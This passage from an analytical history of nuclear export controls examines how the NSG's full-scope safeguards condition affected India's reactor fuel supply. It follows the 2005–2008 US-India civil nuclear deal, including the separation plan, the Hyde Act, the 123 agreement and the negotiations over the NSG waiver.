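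Foreign refusals account for part of the shortfall. India could not build reactors larger than 500 megawatts, and smaller ones produce more expensive electricity. It also had trouble making enough heavy water and keeping it from leaking. But senior Indian sources told Moody that the main reason was lack of money. The long delay at Kudankulam had little to do with the condition either, because the project was exempt. In the 1990s it stalled partly over how India would repay the Russian loan. Its first reactor entered commercial operation only in December 2014, according to World Nuclear News' *Auditor finds deficiencies in Kudankulam 1 and 2 project*.

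The cost is easier to measure in uranium. The natural uranium that these reactors burn is on the trigger list, so India could use only what it mined. In the early 2000s it finished new reactors faster than it opened mines. The Comptroller and Auditor General of India's *Performance Audit on Management of fuel for Pressurised Heavy Water Reactors* (2008) shows what followed:

| Indian heavy water reactors | Before the shortage | During the shortage |
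|---|---|---|
| Installed capacity | 2,400 megawatts (2002) | 3,580 megawatts (March 2007) |
| Electricity generated | 16,814 million kilowatt-hours (2002–03) | 14,405 million kilowatt-hours (2007–08) |
| Capacity factor (output as a share of the maximum possible) | 80 per cent (2002–03) | 50 per cent (2007–08) |

India's nuclear capacity had grown by almost half, but its reactors were generating 14 per cent less electricity. The auditor put the output lost to the fuel shortage at 21,845 million kilowatt-hours, worth about 60 billion rupees.

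These figures allow a rough estimate of the uranium shortfall in tonnes. A heavy water reactor typically gets about 7,000 megawatt-days of heat from a tonne of natural uranium and turns a little under 30 per cent of it into electricity. On those assumptions, India used about 300 tonnes of uranium to produce its 2007–08 output. It would have needed a little over 500 tonnes to run 3,580 megawatts of capacity at the earlier rate of 80 per cent. The gap of some 200 tonnes a year was tiny compared with world production, which was then more than 40,000 tonnes. Any of several exporters could have supplied that amount under one modest contract if the rule had allowed it.

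The auditor nevertheless blamed the Department of Atomic Energy. The state mining company had planned to produce only 46 per cent of the uranium the reactors would need between 2001 and 2008. It could mine more ore than it could process, and by March 2007 it had more than 93,000 tonnes of unmilled ore. Work on three better deposits had fallen far behind, in part because the authorities were late with environmental applications. The department had also obtained approval for four new reactors knowing they would lack fuel, and had not made this clear enough to the cabinet.

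The auditor had a good case, even though an auditor who examines a department will naturally find mistakes. A new mine takes 10 to 15 years from the start of exploration. India's planners had known since at least 1992 that they could not count on imports, so they had enough time to open one. There was enough ore in the ground for the reactors India had. Supply for the full 10,000-megawatt programme is more doubtful, because it would need 101,600 tonnes over 40 years and India had only about 71,000 tonnes that were economic to mine.

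India could have coped with either the embargo or its own bad planning alone. By keeping India out of the world market, the condition made the effects of that planning worse and gave India a strong reason to seek a change in the rules.

The condition held back India's electricity generation but did not stop its weapon programme. India tested nuclear weapons six years after the Warsaw decision. The condition may also have worked against its purpose. In 2006, only six of India's 22 power reactors, finished or under construction, were under safeguards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India*. India had begun those six with foreign suppliers. If suppliers had kept selling reactors with item-specific safeguards, inspectors would probably have seen a larger share of the programme. But Indian engineers might have learned from each import how to build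 better reactors outside inspection, as they had from the Canadian ones.

### Three states that accepted inspection

Argentina, Brazil and South Africa had also refused full-scope safeguards for years, and all three accepted them in the second half of 1991. The NSG's common condition cannot have been the cause, because members adopted it only in April 1992. Conditions that individual suppliers had set earlier could still have mattered. The table shows how much business each state had with suppliers when it decided to accept safeguards.

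| State | Full-scope safeguards | Weapon capability in 1991 | Main business with suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | Signed in December 1991 | Enrichment outside safeguards, no bomb | A half-built German reactor |
| Brazil | Signed in December 1991, jointly with Argentina | Enrichment outside safeguards, no bomb | A half-built German reactor |
| South Africa | Signed in September 1991 | Had built and dismantled six bombs | Two French reactors in operation |
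| Pakistan | Refused | Able to make a bomb | Wanted reactors and fuel |
| Israel | Refused | An unacknowledged arsenal | Very little, as it had no nuclear power stations |

Refusing to supply Argentina at first had the opposite of the intended effect. After the United States cut off enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors, the military government secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia, and announced it in November 1983. Brazil's armed forces ran their own enrichment programme, separate from the safeguarded plants that West Germany had sold the country.

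Elected civilians took over in Argentina in December 1983, and Brazil's military handed over power in 1985. The two presidents began to coordinate nuclear policy that year and later visited each other's enrichment plants. In 1990 their successors renounced nuclear explosives together, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency to inspect each other. Germany was building reactors in both countries, but it made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply only in 1990, so most of the change in policy came before that condition.

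Supply conditions explain why Argentina and Brazil finally admitted the IAEA better than they explain the two countries' first steps. Mutual inspection might have been enough if they had wanted only to reassure each other, but Germany and the United States required IAEA inspection of all their nuclear activities. Argentina's next moves also suggest that nuclear trade mattered. It adhered to the NSG's guidelines in December 1992 and attended the next plenary as an observer, and by late 1993 Strulak considered its membership imminent. Argentina wanted to sell reactors as well as buy equipment, and the group's approval made both easier.

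South Africa is weaker evidence that supply conditions work. It had its own enrichment plant, so the American refusal to supply fuel mattered much less, and it built its bombs while that refusal was in effect. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in September 1989, decided within months to dismantle them. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Namibia was about to become independent, so the threat the government had used to justify the bombs was receding. De Klerk was also preparing to end apartheid and the country's isolation, of which the nuclear embargo was a small part. Some historians add that the white government did not want to leave the weapons to its successors. South Africa had already taken the bombs apart when it joined the NPT in July 1991 and signed its safeguards agreement in September, so meeting the supply condition required little more of it.

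### Pakistan and Israel

Pakistan faced the same restrictions as the three states that gave way, and had more to gain from imports than Israel did. Its stated reason for refusing was that India refused too, which no offer of reactors could change. When Canada stopped supplying fuel for a reactor in Karachi in 1976, Pakistan learned to make the fuel itself. It obtained centrifuge technology for enrichment from Europe, largely by buying components that suppliers did not yet control.

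Restrictions limited how much weapon material Pakistan could make. Sanctions had kept the country from importing uranium for decades, so Mian, Nayyar and Rajaraman, in *Exploring Uranium Resource Constraints on Fissile Material Production in Pakistan*, use its own production, which they estimate at about 40 tonnes a year, to set a ceiling on what it could have made since the late 1970s. Even so, 40 tonnes of natural uranium would yield about 180 kilograms of weapon-grade material if the enrichment plant left 0.3 per cent uranium-235 in its waste. That would be enough for six or seven bombs a year, based on the IAEA's figure of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per bomb. Any uranium that Pakistan put into reactors, for electricity or plutonium, would reduce that number.

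Suppliers had almost no leverage over Israel. France had helped it build the reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert, around 1960, before the NPT or any supplier group existed. Israel had hostile neighbours to deter, and because it had no nuclear power stations to fuel, it could decline full-scope safeguards for decades without a shortage like India's.

All six states faced some form of the condition from at least one major supplier, so the condition alone cannot explain why three accepted it and three refused. Security fits the split better, since India, Pakistan and Israel each had a rival that they thought might destroy or defeat them, while Argentina, Brazil and South Africa faced modest or fading dangers. Changes of government also fit the three acceptances, but India and Pakistan still refused when their governments changed and their security did not. With six cases and several causes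 changing at once, nobody can say exactly how much supply conditions contributed. They seem to have mattered most where leaders already wanted to abandon the weapon option and had reactors to finish.

### Do restrictions stop, delay or redirect programmes?

Wider comparisons have produced similar results. Petrovics (2018), in *Nuclear (De)Proliferation*, combined 14 existing datasets into one of more than 8,000 observations, each covering one country in one year between 1945 and 2012. She found that policies were more effective when they reduced a state's demand for nuclear weapons than when they reduced its ability to make them. The signal a policy sent about the target's security mattered most, and the most common coercive measures were more likely to encourage proliferation than to reverse it.

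The finding fits India and Pakistan, but governments tend to use coercion against the states most determined to build weapons. Those states would often have continued anyway, so a programme that continues under pressure does not prove that the pressure made it worse. The study also covers counterproliferation policy in general, and a threat or a sanction differs from a standing condition on reactor sales. In later work, Petrovics argued in *The Right Tool* (2021) that researchers who record only success or failure overlook perverse reactions. Argentina's secret enrichment plant would be one example, because a study that recorded only whether Argentina had built a bomb would count the restrictions there as a success.

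R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear researcher, is more sceptical about restrictions. In an article reported by Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he argued that governments relied too much on limiting access to the market for technologies used to make nuclear fuel. He considered it "misguided" to believe that most countries needed imports to develop nuclear weapons. India's weapon programme supports his argument, but a lack of imports left its power reactors running at half capacity. A state can be short of fuel for electricity and still have enough for weapons, because a bomb takes a few kilograms of plutonium, whereas a fleet of power stations takes hundreds of tonnes of uranium every year.

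Restrictions also push buyers towards other sellers. SIPRI warned that stricter NSG conditions might lead importers to turn to suppliers outside the group or make the items themselves, which would multiply the sources without any gain for non-proliferation. India did both, getting fuel for Tarapur from China and building its own heavy water reactors. These alternative sources can outlast the original refusal. Braun and Chyba describe "rings" of clandestine exchange that had begun to interact and support one another, and conclude that governments have to address demand as well as supply. Pakistan first bought centrifuge parts abroad while suppliers tried to stop it, then became a source of the technology itself. From the late 1980s, the network around A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's enrichment programme, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

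## Why did the United States seek a waiver, and what did India offer?

### The joint statement of July 2005

Since 1975 the United States had pressed other suppliers to require full-scope safeguards, but on 18 July 2005 President George W. Bush promised India's prime minister, Manmohan Singh, that he would try to exempt India from that condition. The two governments had been drawing closer for several years. In January 2004 they had started Next Steps in Strategic Partnership, a programme that covered space, civil nuclear energy and dual-use goods but left the full-scope condition in place.

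The *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh* (2005) set out what each side would do. Bush would ask Congress to change American law and would "work with friends and allies to adjust international regimes", which meant mainly the NSG's guidelines. He would also encourage other suppliers to consider selling fuel for Tarapur, although his State Department had called a Russian shipment of that fuel a violation in 2001.

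Singh promised that India would take on the same responsibilities as "other leading countries with advanced nuclear technology", and expected the same benefits. The two leaders avoided the term "nuclear-weapon state", a status the treaty does not allow India to have. A year later Singh told his parliament that the text nevertheless acknowledged India's military facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service, he said India would not have to accept full-scope safeguards or curbs on its weapon work, and would be "very much on par" with the five nuclear-weapon states in these respects.

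### Why the Bush administration wanted it

Condoleezza Rice, then Secretary of State, gave the official reasons in a newspaper article, *Our Opportunity With India* (2006). She wrote that the agreement would bring IAEA inspectors into India's civil programme, improve energy security and the environment, help both economies and strengthen the partnership between the two democracies. Robert Joseph, the under secretary responsible for arms control, had already told senators that the United States wanted a broad strategic partnership that would encourage India's emergence as a "positive force" (*Hearing on U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Initiative*, 2005).

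The non-proliferation reason for seeking the waiver was that India, a target of American policy for 30 years, might be more useful as an ally. India had exported little that caused concern, and the administration hoped to bring it into what officials called the "nonproliferation mainstream", with export controls that matched the suppliers'.

The energy argument was weaker. India's economy was growing fast and Singh wanted the country to depend less on imported oil and gas, but nuclear power supplied only about 3 per cent of its energy. Henry Sokolski, who ran a non-proliferation institute in Washington, thought India would gain more from greater efficiency and a freer energy market. Brahma Chellaney, an Indian strategic analyst, preferred clean coal and renewables to imported reactors.

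American companies hoped to sell reactors to India. In September 2008, while Congress was considering the final agreement, India's foreign secretary wrote that his government intended to start talks with US firms about at least 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity at two sites. He added that both sides had to accept the terms and the electricity had to be affordable, so the letter did not guarantee an order.

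Rice's list did not include China, but many observers saw the new relationship with India as an effort to "counterbalance" China's rise, the Congressional Research Service (2005) reported that September. Ashley Tellis, who advised the American negotiators, considered the relationship in terms of the future balance of power in Asia in a study for the Carnegie Endowment (2005). In March 2005 a senior American official said the goal was to help India become a major world power, adding, "We understand fully the implications, including the military implications, of that statement," according to Arab News (2005). Three months later the two countries signed a ten-year defence agreement.

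The China motive is therefore an inference, but it explains a good deal. A government that wanted only to limit India's nuclear weapons would hardly have spoken so calmly about the military implications of Indian power, and would have had less reason to offer nuclear trade. Jim Leach, a Republican congressman, suggested supporting India for a permanent seat on the UN Security Council instead. Nicholas Burns, the State Department's chief negotiator, told senators that India itself had made civil nuclear cooperation the central issue.

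### New promises and old ones

India made eight promises in the joint statement, about half of which described what it was already doing.

| India's promise in July 2005 | How much was new |
|---|---|
| Separate civil from military nuclear facilities | New |
| Declare the civil facilities to the IAEA | New |
| Put the civil facilities under safeguards | New for most of them |
| Sign an Additional Protocol for the civil facilities | New |
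| Continue its moratorium on nuclear tests | Existing policy |
| Work for a treaty to end production of material for weapons | Existing policy |
| Keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states without it | Existing policy |
| Tighten export controls and follow the suppliers' guidelines | Partly new: India passed the main law in May 2005 but had not formally adhered to the guidelines |

Robert Einhorn, a former American non-proliferation official, told Congress in October 2005 that several of the promises were "simply reaffirmations of existing positions". The Indian embassy also described all the promises except the safeguards commitments as existing policy. *Implementation of the India-United States Joint Statement of July 18, 2005* (2006), by India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists the last four promises in the table among those India had already fulfilled.

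Supporters of the deal argued that India's restated promise to maintain its test moratorium had value because it would turn a unilateral policy into a commitment to the United States. India also agreed to adhere to the NSG's export guidelines, which it had long resisted because the group changes them from time to time and India had no vote on them. It declared its adherence in a letter to the IAEA on 8 September 2008, two days after the group granted the waiver.

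### The separation plan

Dividing the facilities was the hardest part, because India had never separated its military and civil programmes. Its weapons work had grown out of its nuclear power research, often at the same sites and with the same staff. Singh and Bush announced a separation plan in New Delhi on 2 March 2006, and on 11 May Singh gave parliament the names of the reactors. Chellaney (2007) reprinted the official text as *India's final Nuclear Separation Plan*.

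| Offered for safeguards | Reactors | Situation in 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Tarapur 1 and 2, Rajasthan 1 and 2 | Already under safeguards |
| 2006 | Kudankulam 1 and 2 | Under construction; India had accepted safeguards in 1988 |
| 2007 | Rajasthan 5 | Under construction |
| 2008 | Rajasthan 6 | Under construction |
| 2010 | Rajasthan 3 and 4 | Operating without safeguards |
| 2012 | Kakrapar 1 and 2 | Operating without safeguards |
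| 2014 | Narora 1 and 2 | Operating without safeguards |

The table lists 14 of the 22 power reactors that India had in operation or under construction, not counting its breeders. Singh told parliament that the plan would raise the share of capacity under safeguards from 19 to 65 per cent. Much of that increase required no concession from India, because the two Russian reactors at Kudankulam, which would together add 2,000 megawatts, would have been under safeguards anyway. The eight reactors that India newly offered, at 220 megawatts each, would add 1,760 megawatts.

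India did not open its other eight power reactors to inspectors, including two at Kalpakkam, on the south-east coast (Varadarajan, 2006). It also kept out its two fast breeder reactors there, one running and one under construction. A breeder is designed to produce more plutonium than it consumes, and India said its breeder programme was still at the research stage. India also left its enrichment plants, most of its reprocessing plants, the research reactor Dhruva and a prototype submarine reactor off the civil list.

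The plan covered some of the plants that serve the civil reactors. India offered to place six fuel plants in Hyderabad under safeguards by 2008 and two storage pools for spent fuel by 2009. After 2010, it would accept safeguards at the Tarapur reprocessing plant in "campaign" mode, with inspectors present only while the plant was handling safeguarded fuel. India would designate three heavy water plants as civil but considered safeguards on them irrelevant. It said the same of nine research institutes, including a cancer hospital and an institute of mathematics.

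India chose to close CIRUS in 2010. The reactor had produced the plutonium for the 1974 test and stood inside the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, near Bombay. In his *Statement regarding the discussion on Civil Nuclear Energy Cooperation* (2006), Singh said he preferred shutting it down to allowing "intrusive inspections" at a site so important to national security. For the same reason, India offered to move the French-supplied fuel from another research reactor, Apsara, to a place where inspectors could see it.

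India would also exclude a facility from the civil category if it stood within a larger site of strategic importance, even if it did no military work. Supplying electricity to the public did not make a reactor civil. Under these criteria, a civil facility was one that India had judged irrelevant to its weapon programme, and the government kept the right to make the same judgement about any reactor it might build later.

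This let each government describe the plan truthfully but quite differently. The U.S. State Department (2006) announced that India would place "all future civilian" power and breeder reactors under safeguards. Singh told parliament that, because India alone would decide which reactors were civil, it could build new ones for civil or military use without constraint. The American negotiators do not seem to have moved him far. According to the Arms Control Association's *Bush, Singh Advance Nuclear Deal*, the plan largely matched the Indian position before the last days of talks, and Singh had already given the 65 per cent figure in a speech on 27 February.

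### The IAEA agreement and "corrective measures"

India had to negotiate an agreement with the IAEA before inspectors could enter the facilities newly designated as civilian. Singh's coalition depended on the votes of communist and other left-wing parties, which feared that nuclear cooperation would lead to a strategic alliance with the United States. They let the talks begin in November 2007 but withdrew their support on 9 July 2008, when the government sent the text to the agency's board. Singh won a confidence vote on 22 July by 275 votes to 256, and the board approved the agreement by consensus on 1 August.

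The agreement is an umbrella agreement, so it can cover facilities that India has not yet built. India first declares the facilities that it intends to put under safeguards, then notifies the IAEA as each becomes ready, and the agency adds it to an annex. The agreement does not oblige India to list any particular new facility or to follow the separation plan. India has an incentive to do so because only a safeguarded facility may receive foreign supplies. Anil Kakodkar, chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission, said in July 2008 that India would identify a facility as civil only if it benefited from full cooperation.

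Critics worried most about a phrase in the agreement's preamble that allows India to take "corrective measures" to keep its civil reactors running if foreign suppliers cut off their fuel. Singh had told parliament in 2006 that he wanted such protection because of what had happened at Tarapur. Neither he nor the agreement defined the measures. Kakodkar called them "unspecified sovereign actions". India might, for instance, remove a reactor or its fuel from safeguards during a cut-off, even one it had provoked by testing a weapon.

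Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, answered that the agreement's specific clauses on termination overrode any general language. He had the better legal argument, since a preamble normally helps to interpret duties and does not cancel them. The State Department added that India regarded the safeguards as permanent. If they lapsed, a separate bilateral agreement with the United States would still require India to accept equivalent safeguards on American supplies, but not on fuel from other countries. But India had insisted on the phrase and refused to explain it, so other governments could not be sure how India would act if its fuel ran short.

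India's Additional Protocol requires much less than the IAEA's model. The IAEA designed the model after failing to detect undeclared nuclear work in Iraq, and it gives inspectors more information and wider access so that they can find such work. India's version leaves out most of this and requires only information about its nuclear exports. A full protocol would have made little sense in a country that openly kept military facilities closed to inspectors. When the suppliers voted on the waiver, they had only India's promise to sign a protocol. The IAEA board approved the text six months later, in March 2009.

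### What India refused

The promise to support a treaty against making fissile material for weapons required little of India. Governments were supposed to negotiate the treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva but had made hardly any progress, and India could continue production until they finished. Four of the five nuclear-weapon states had formally stopped producing fissile material for weapons, but Singh told parliament in August 2006, "We are not willing to accept a moratorium on the production of fissile material."

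The United States did not press India hard to curtail production, though India might have refused under any pressure. Joseph said in 2005 that the United States still wanted this but would "not insist on it for purposes of this civil nuclear initiative". The administration thus gave up its most valuable possible demand before the two sides had finished the separation plan, and nobody found out whether India would have conceded more to get uranium that its reactors badly needed.

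India kept its voluntary moratorium on nuclear testing but declined to sign the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which would have made the moratorium legally binding. Srivastava (2008), a trade and security specialist, explained the Indian position in *NSG Waiver for India*. India had tested its newer weapon designs only in 1998 and might want to check them again if China, Pakistan or the United States resumed testing. If it did, it was prepared to explain itself to its suppliers and let them decide whether to stop trading.

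### The Hyde Act and the 123 agreement

Even if the NSG agreed, the American full-scope condition of 1978 still applied, and India's 1998 tests had triggered a separate ban on exports to states that tested. Congress dealt with both obstacles in the Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act (the Hyde Act). The House passed its version in July 2006 by 359 votes to 68, and the Senate passed its own in November by 85 to 12. Bush signed the act on 18 December.

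Under the Act, the president could exempt an agreement with India from the full-scope requirement and disregard India's 1998 tests. He first had to certify that seven conditions had been met. They included a credible separation plan, an IAEA board decision on safeguards and substantial progress on an Additional Protocol. India also had to follow the suppliers' export guidelines, support a treaty on fissile material, and support efforts to stop the spread of enrichment and reprocessing. The last condition was that the NSG decide by consensus to exempt India.

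That final requirement addressed a fear that the United States would act alone and break the suppliers' rule. At a hearing in September 2005, Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman of the House committee on foreign affairs, had asked for an assurance that the administration would respect the NSG's guidelines even if it failed to change them. Joseph replied that the administration would do nothing to undercut the group. Because the Act included the condition, any other member could hold up American trade with India as well as its own.

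The Act lifted the penalty for past tests only. If India exploded another device, American exports would have to end unless the president waived the cut-off on national security grounds and Congress let the waiver stand. Congress also wanted to stop India from preparing for such a penalty, so it declared as policy that any Indian fuel reserve should match "reasonable reactor operating requirements". It added that if the United States halted supplies, it should persuade other countries to halt theirs. When Bush signed the Act, he said he would treat these statements of policy as advisory.

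The two governments meanwhile negotiated the nuclear trade agreement itself, known as the "123 agreement" after the section of the Atomic Energy Act that requires one. The text, which they announced on 27 July 2007, does not mention nuclear tests. Either government may end the agreement for any reason on a year's notice, and may stop cooperation during that year if it concludes that talks cannot settle the problem. The governments must first consult and consider whether the problem arose from a changed security environment or from similar actions by other states. India could cite that requirement to defend a test that followed a Chinese or Pakistani one.

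Srivastava described the consultation as a joint body that would decide within 12 months whether a test justified ending cooperation. The Congressional Research Service instead concluded that the United States had to listen, but that the outcome of the talks could not limit its right to end cooperation. The United States could also demand the return of material and equipment it had supplied, and any plutonium made from them, if it gave notice before the agreement ended. Taking back the fuel and components of a working power station would be difficult in practice.

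The fuel clauses were harder to reconcile with the Act. In the 123 agreement, the United States promised to support an Indian fuel reserve large enough to guard against disruption over the lifetime of the reactors. If supplies failed, it and India would convene friendly countries, such as Russia, France and Britain, to restore supply. India's foreign secretary concluded that his country was entitled to a reserve for the reactors' lifetime. A spokesperson for the governing Congress Party said that such stocks would keep the reactors running even if suppliers stopped trading after an Indian test.

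The State Department told Congress that the promises covered only disruptions that were not India's fault and would lapse if the United States ended the agreement over a nuclear test. Bush called them political commitments, not legally binding ones. Members of Congress were uneasy, so they wrote the administration's interpretation into the law approving the agreement. They also repeated the two policies on fuel that Bush had called advisory in 2006, and this time he recorded no disagreement.

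Congress passed the law approving the agreement in a hurry, after the NSG's decision and shortly before the 2008 elections, skipping the usual 30 days of consultation. The House approved it on 27 September by 298 votes to 117, and the Senate on 1 October by 86 to 13. The number of House votes against had grown by almost three-quarters since 2006 but was never close to a majority. The agreement entered into force on 6 December.

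### The argument for the bargain

Supporters accepted that India was not going to disarm. The treaty does not allow India to join as a nuclear-weapon state, so Srivastava considered asking it to join a "dead end". According to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, Rice told senators in April 2006 that earlier restrictions "had no effect on India's development of nuclear weapons" and had not prevented the 1998 tests. If the choice was between inspecting six power reactors and 14, supporters thought 14 was better. ElBaradei, who had no strategic interest in India's rise, said he had always favoured practical steps towards safeguards everywhere, and he also expected safety to improve.

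Critics could accept these points about the treaty and still question what the deal gained. Inspections limit a weapons programme only if they cover something the programme needs, and India had kept what its programme needed outside inspection. "There will be no capping of our strategic programme," Singh assured parliament. The suppliers' guidelines already had an exception for safety. Rice also overstated the failure of the old policy, because India's uranium shortage gave the United States something to bargain with.

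The administration's other main argument was that India would become a partner against proliferation elsewhere, and Iran was an early test. India voted with the United States at the IAEA in September 2005, when the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement, and again in February 2006, when the board reported Iran to the UN Security Council. Before the second vote, the American ambassador in New Delhi warned publicly that Congress would reject the nuclear deal if India voted the other way. The votes are evidence that the deal gave the United States influence, but India's support was guarded. India said in explaining its first vote that it opposed declaring Iran non-compliant, and in September 2006 it joined a summit declaration that supported Iran's choices on the fuel cycle.

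### The argument against it

Three former US officials, Fred McGoldrick, Harold Bengelsdorf and Lawrence Scheinman, argued in October 2005 that India would receive acceptance as a de facto nuclear-weapon state and access to the world market in return for "largely symbolic concessions". The separation plan, which came five months later, partly answered this criticism by placing eight additional reactors under permanent safeguards. It did not address Einhorn's point about the other promises, and it did not limit production for weapons.

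The more serious charge was that the trade would help India make bombs. India had too little domestic uranium for both its power stations and its weapons, so every tonne it imported for electricity would free a tonne of its own for weapons. In The Times of India in December 2005, the Indian strategist K. Subrahmanyam advised the government to declare as many power reactors civil as it could, fuel them from abroad and keep native uranium for weapon-grade plutonium. The administration cited the number of reactors on the civil list as the measure of its success. By Subrahmanyam's reasoning, each reactor added to that list would also let India save more uranium for weapons.

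The argument was partly legal, because Article I of the treaty forbids the United States to help India make nuclear weapons. The administration replied that India could already expand its arsenal and that there was no evidence it planned to use the additional uranium to do so. Tellis calculated that India's eight unsafeguarded heavy water reactors could produce more than 12,000 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium, enough for over 2,000 weapons, using uranium from India's own deposits.

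Tellis showed that India's uranium ore reserves did not limit its arsenal, and that no Indian planner wanted one as large as the reserves would allow. But India was short of mined uranium. The Congressional Research Service similarly objected that the official reply ignored the constraint of running the civil and military programmes on domestic uranium at the same time. It added that India's intentions had no bearing on whether the United States was keeping its promise under Article I. The administration's best remaining answer was that the eight reactors moving under safeguards could no longer make plutonium for bombs, though its own assessment described their potential to do so as "theoretical".

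Knowledge could also pass between the civil and military programmes. Inspectors account for material but cannot track what an engineer learns. American advice on running one of the civil 220-megawatt reactors would apply equally to a military reactor of the same design, just as experience with Canadian reactors had helped India build its own. Some Indian commentators replied that the United States had little to teach India about these reactors.

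Other critics were concerned about the effect on countries that had kept the rules. Treaty members had endorsed full-scope safeguards as a condition of supply in 1995 and again in 2000. In 2000, the American ambassador considered whether to relax this condition for India and Pakistan and reported, "The answer from NPT parties is clearly no." Members that had given up weapons to gain access to nuclear trade might become less willing to accept stricter inspections or to forgo enrichment. China might also cite the exception for India to justify selling reactors to Pakistan, and it reportedly preferred general criteria to an exception for one country.

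Rice replied that the agreement was "unique because India is unique", according to Rediff, an Indian news site. She argued that India was a democracy with a good export record, unlike Iran and North Korea. But hardly anyone proposed to supply those two states. Her argument offered nothing to treaty members that also had good records and had accepted full-scope safeguards, and another supplier could still decide that its own customer was unique.

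## How was the waiver agreed, and what does it permit?

In 2008, the United States needed the consent of all 45 NSG members to exempt India. It presented a draft at a special meeting in Vienna on 21 and 22 August, but the members failed to agree. They met again on 4 September and adopted a revised text by consensus on 6 September.

### The six objectors and their conditions

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance. Varadarajan (2008), who covered the August meeting for the Indian newspaper The Hindu, printed their joint opening statement in *NSG statement by the ‘Gang of Six’*. The six asked the group to amend the exemption, not refuse it. They acknowledged India's energy needs and said their amendments would not affect civil cooperation. They also argued that every substantive amendment had a precedent in a Security Council resolution, a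 member's own law or an existing supply agreement. This argument was awkward for the United States, whose own law contained a penalty for testing that its draft for the NSG lacked.

The Dutch foreign minister, Maxime Verhagen, listed the main demands of the six in a letter to parliament, *Brief van de Minister van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2008). They wanted to suspend the exemption if India tested a nuclear weapon and to ban exports to India of enrichment, reprocessing and heavy water technology. New Zealand's disarmament minister, Phil Goff, said in Scoop's *Nuclear Suppliers Group approves Indian exemption* (2008) that his country had also wanted India to accept an Additional Protocol, as well as provisions for reviewing the exemption.

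The six also argued for a reference to the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, but the United States resisted this. Goff had said in August that New Zealand was not asking India to join that treaty or the NPT, according to Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008). The two accounts are compatible if the six wanted the text to mention the test ban without requiring India to sign the treaty.

Other members had doubts too. Goff counted about 50 proposed amendments and named Sweden, Finland and Denmark among the sceptics. The news agency IPS reported that at least 15 to 20 members had proposed amendments. The European Union could not take a common position because, as Verhagen told parliament, France and Britain had actively supported the exemption from the start.

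Some of what the six wanted had been in an earlier American draft. *Comparison of the NSG drafts and what is it for India* (2008), a critical Indian blog post, reproduces the versions of March 2006 and August 2008. The March 2006 version allowed a government to export to India only as long as it was satisfied that India continued to meet all its non-proliferation commitments. The August 2008 version dropped this condition, reportedly because India objected to it. The 2006 draft would have left the judgement to each exporter, but the six wanted a stronger condition, a common rule that took effect without further discussion.

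### Mukherjee's statement

After the August meeting, the United States urged India to accept some of the amendments. Indian officials refused those they considered fatal to the deal, and the revised draft left them out, as Varadarajan reported in *Thirty words that saved the day* (2008). When the members reconvened, India could not attend or vote because it was not a member, so its delegation worked from a hotel across the Danube from the meeting. American negotiators took new wording to the Indians, who accepted, changed or rejected it before it went back to the members. This gave India considerable control over the text.

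The talks began badly for India. On 2 September Howard Berman, the Democratic chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had released the State Department's confidential answers about the bilateral agreement. They confirmed that American fuel promises would not protect India from the consequences of a nuclear test. Ireland and New Zealand asked why the NSG should accept weaker conditions than the United States required for itself.

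A diplomat from one of the six told Varadarajan (2008), in *Last-ditch talks on to avert NSG dead-end*, that an automatic end to supplies after a test had been "our absolute bottom line from the beginning". He conceded that the main opposition came from large suppliers such as Russia and France, more than from India. These suppliers did not want the group to make such a major decision for them.

On 5 September India's external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, issued a statement to reassure the members. According to Varadarajan, Germany, which chaired the group, had been suggesting a statement of this kind for at least a month. Verhagen told parliament that he too had proposed a declaration to India after the August meeting. India had first tried the idea in a letter to the German foreign minister, who was impressed and asked India to send a similar letter to all the members.

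The statement, Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India Shri Pranab Mukherjee*, contained these assurances:

- India remained committed to a "voluntary, unilateral moratorium" on nuclear tests and would not use nuclear weapons first.
- It would work for a treaty to end the production of material for weapons.
- It would not be a source of enrichment or reprocessing technology for others, and supported efforts to limit the spread of that technology.
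- It was working with the IAEA on an Additional Protocol for its civil facilities.

Almost none of this was new. In the commentary *India Gets NSG Waiver*, the American arms control specialist Lewis (2008) considered the passages on testing and weapon material little more than standard wording. Mukherjee did not promise that India would never test, and a government can end a voluntary moratorium whenever it likes. A diplomat from one of the six countries objected that such declarations did not have the same value as text the group had agreed.

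The statement still changed the negotiation, because members could now argue about how to refer to it instead of whether to write a penalty into the waiver. India did not want it attached to the decision. The Netherlands, supported by Norway, proposed mentioning it in the sentence that introduces the exemption, and India agreed after some hesitation. Argentina and Brazil then had the words "without prejudice to national positions thereon" added to the same sentence. Both countries hoped to develop their own fuel cycles and did not want to endorse restricting enrichment and reprocessing as a non-proliferation measure.

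The objectors accepted an informal assurance on enrichment and reprocessing. Rediff's *Behind-the-scene truth of NSG waiver* (2008), relaying a Washington Post report, quotes a senior American official as saying that during the talks "nobody had any plans to transfer such technologies to India in the foreseeable future". Members were also negotiating stricter criteria for these exports to all buyers, and they adopted such criteria in 2011. The Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India* explains that one draft criterion would have required buyers to belong to the NPT. The objectors could therefore expect to get much of what they wanted later, without confronting India over the waiver.

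### The cost of refusing last

India approved a final draft shortly before 11.30 p.m. on 5 September. The Netherlands and Norway had dropped their opposition once the text mentioned Mukherjee's statement, and Switzerland told the Americans by about 1 a.m. that it agreed. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand still objected, and China said it needed more time. Varadarajan's sources also counted Japan among the undecided. Srivastava listed Japan among the waiver's strong supporters, but Japan's critical statement after the vote suggests it had reservations.

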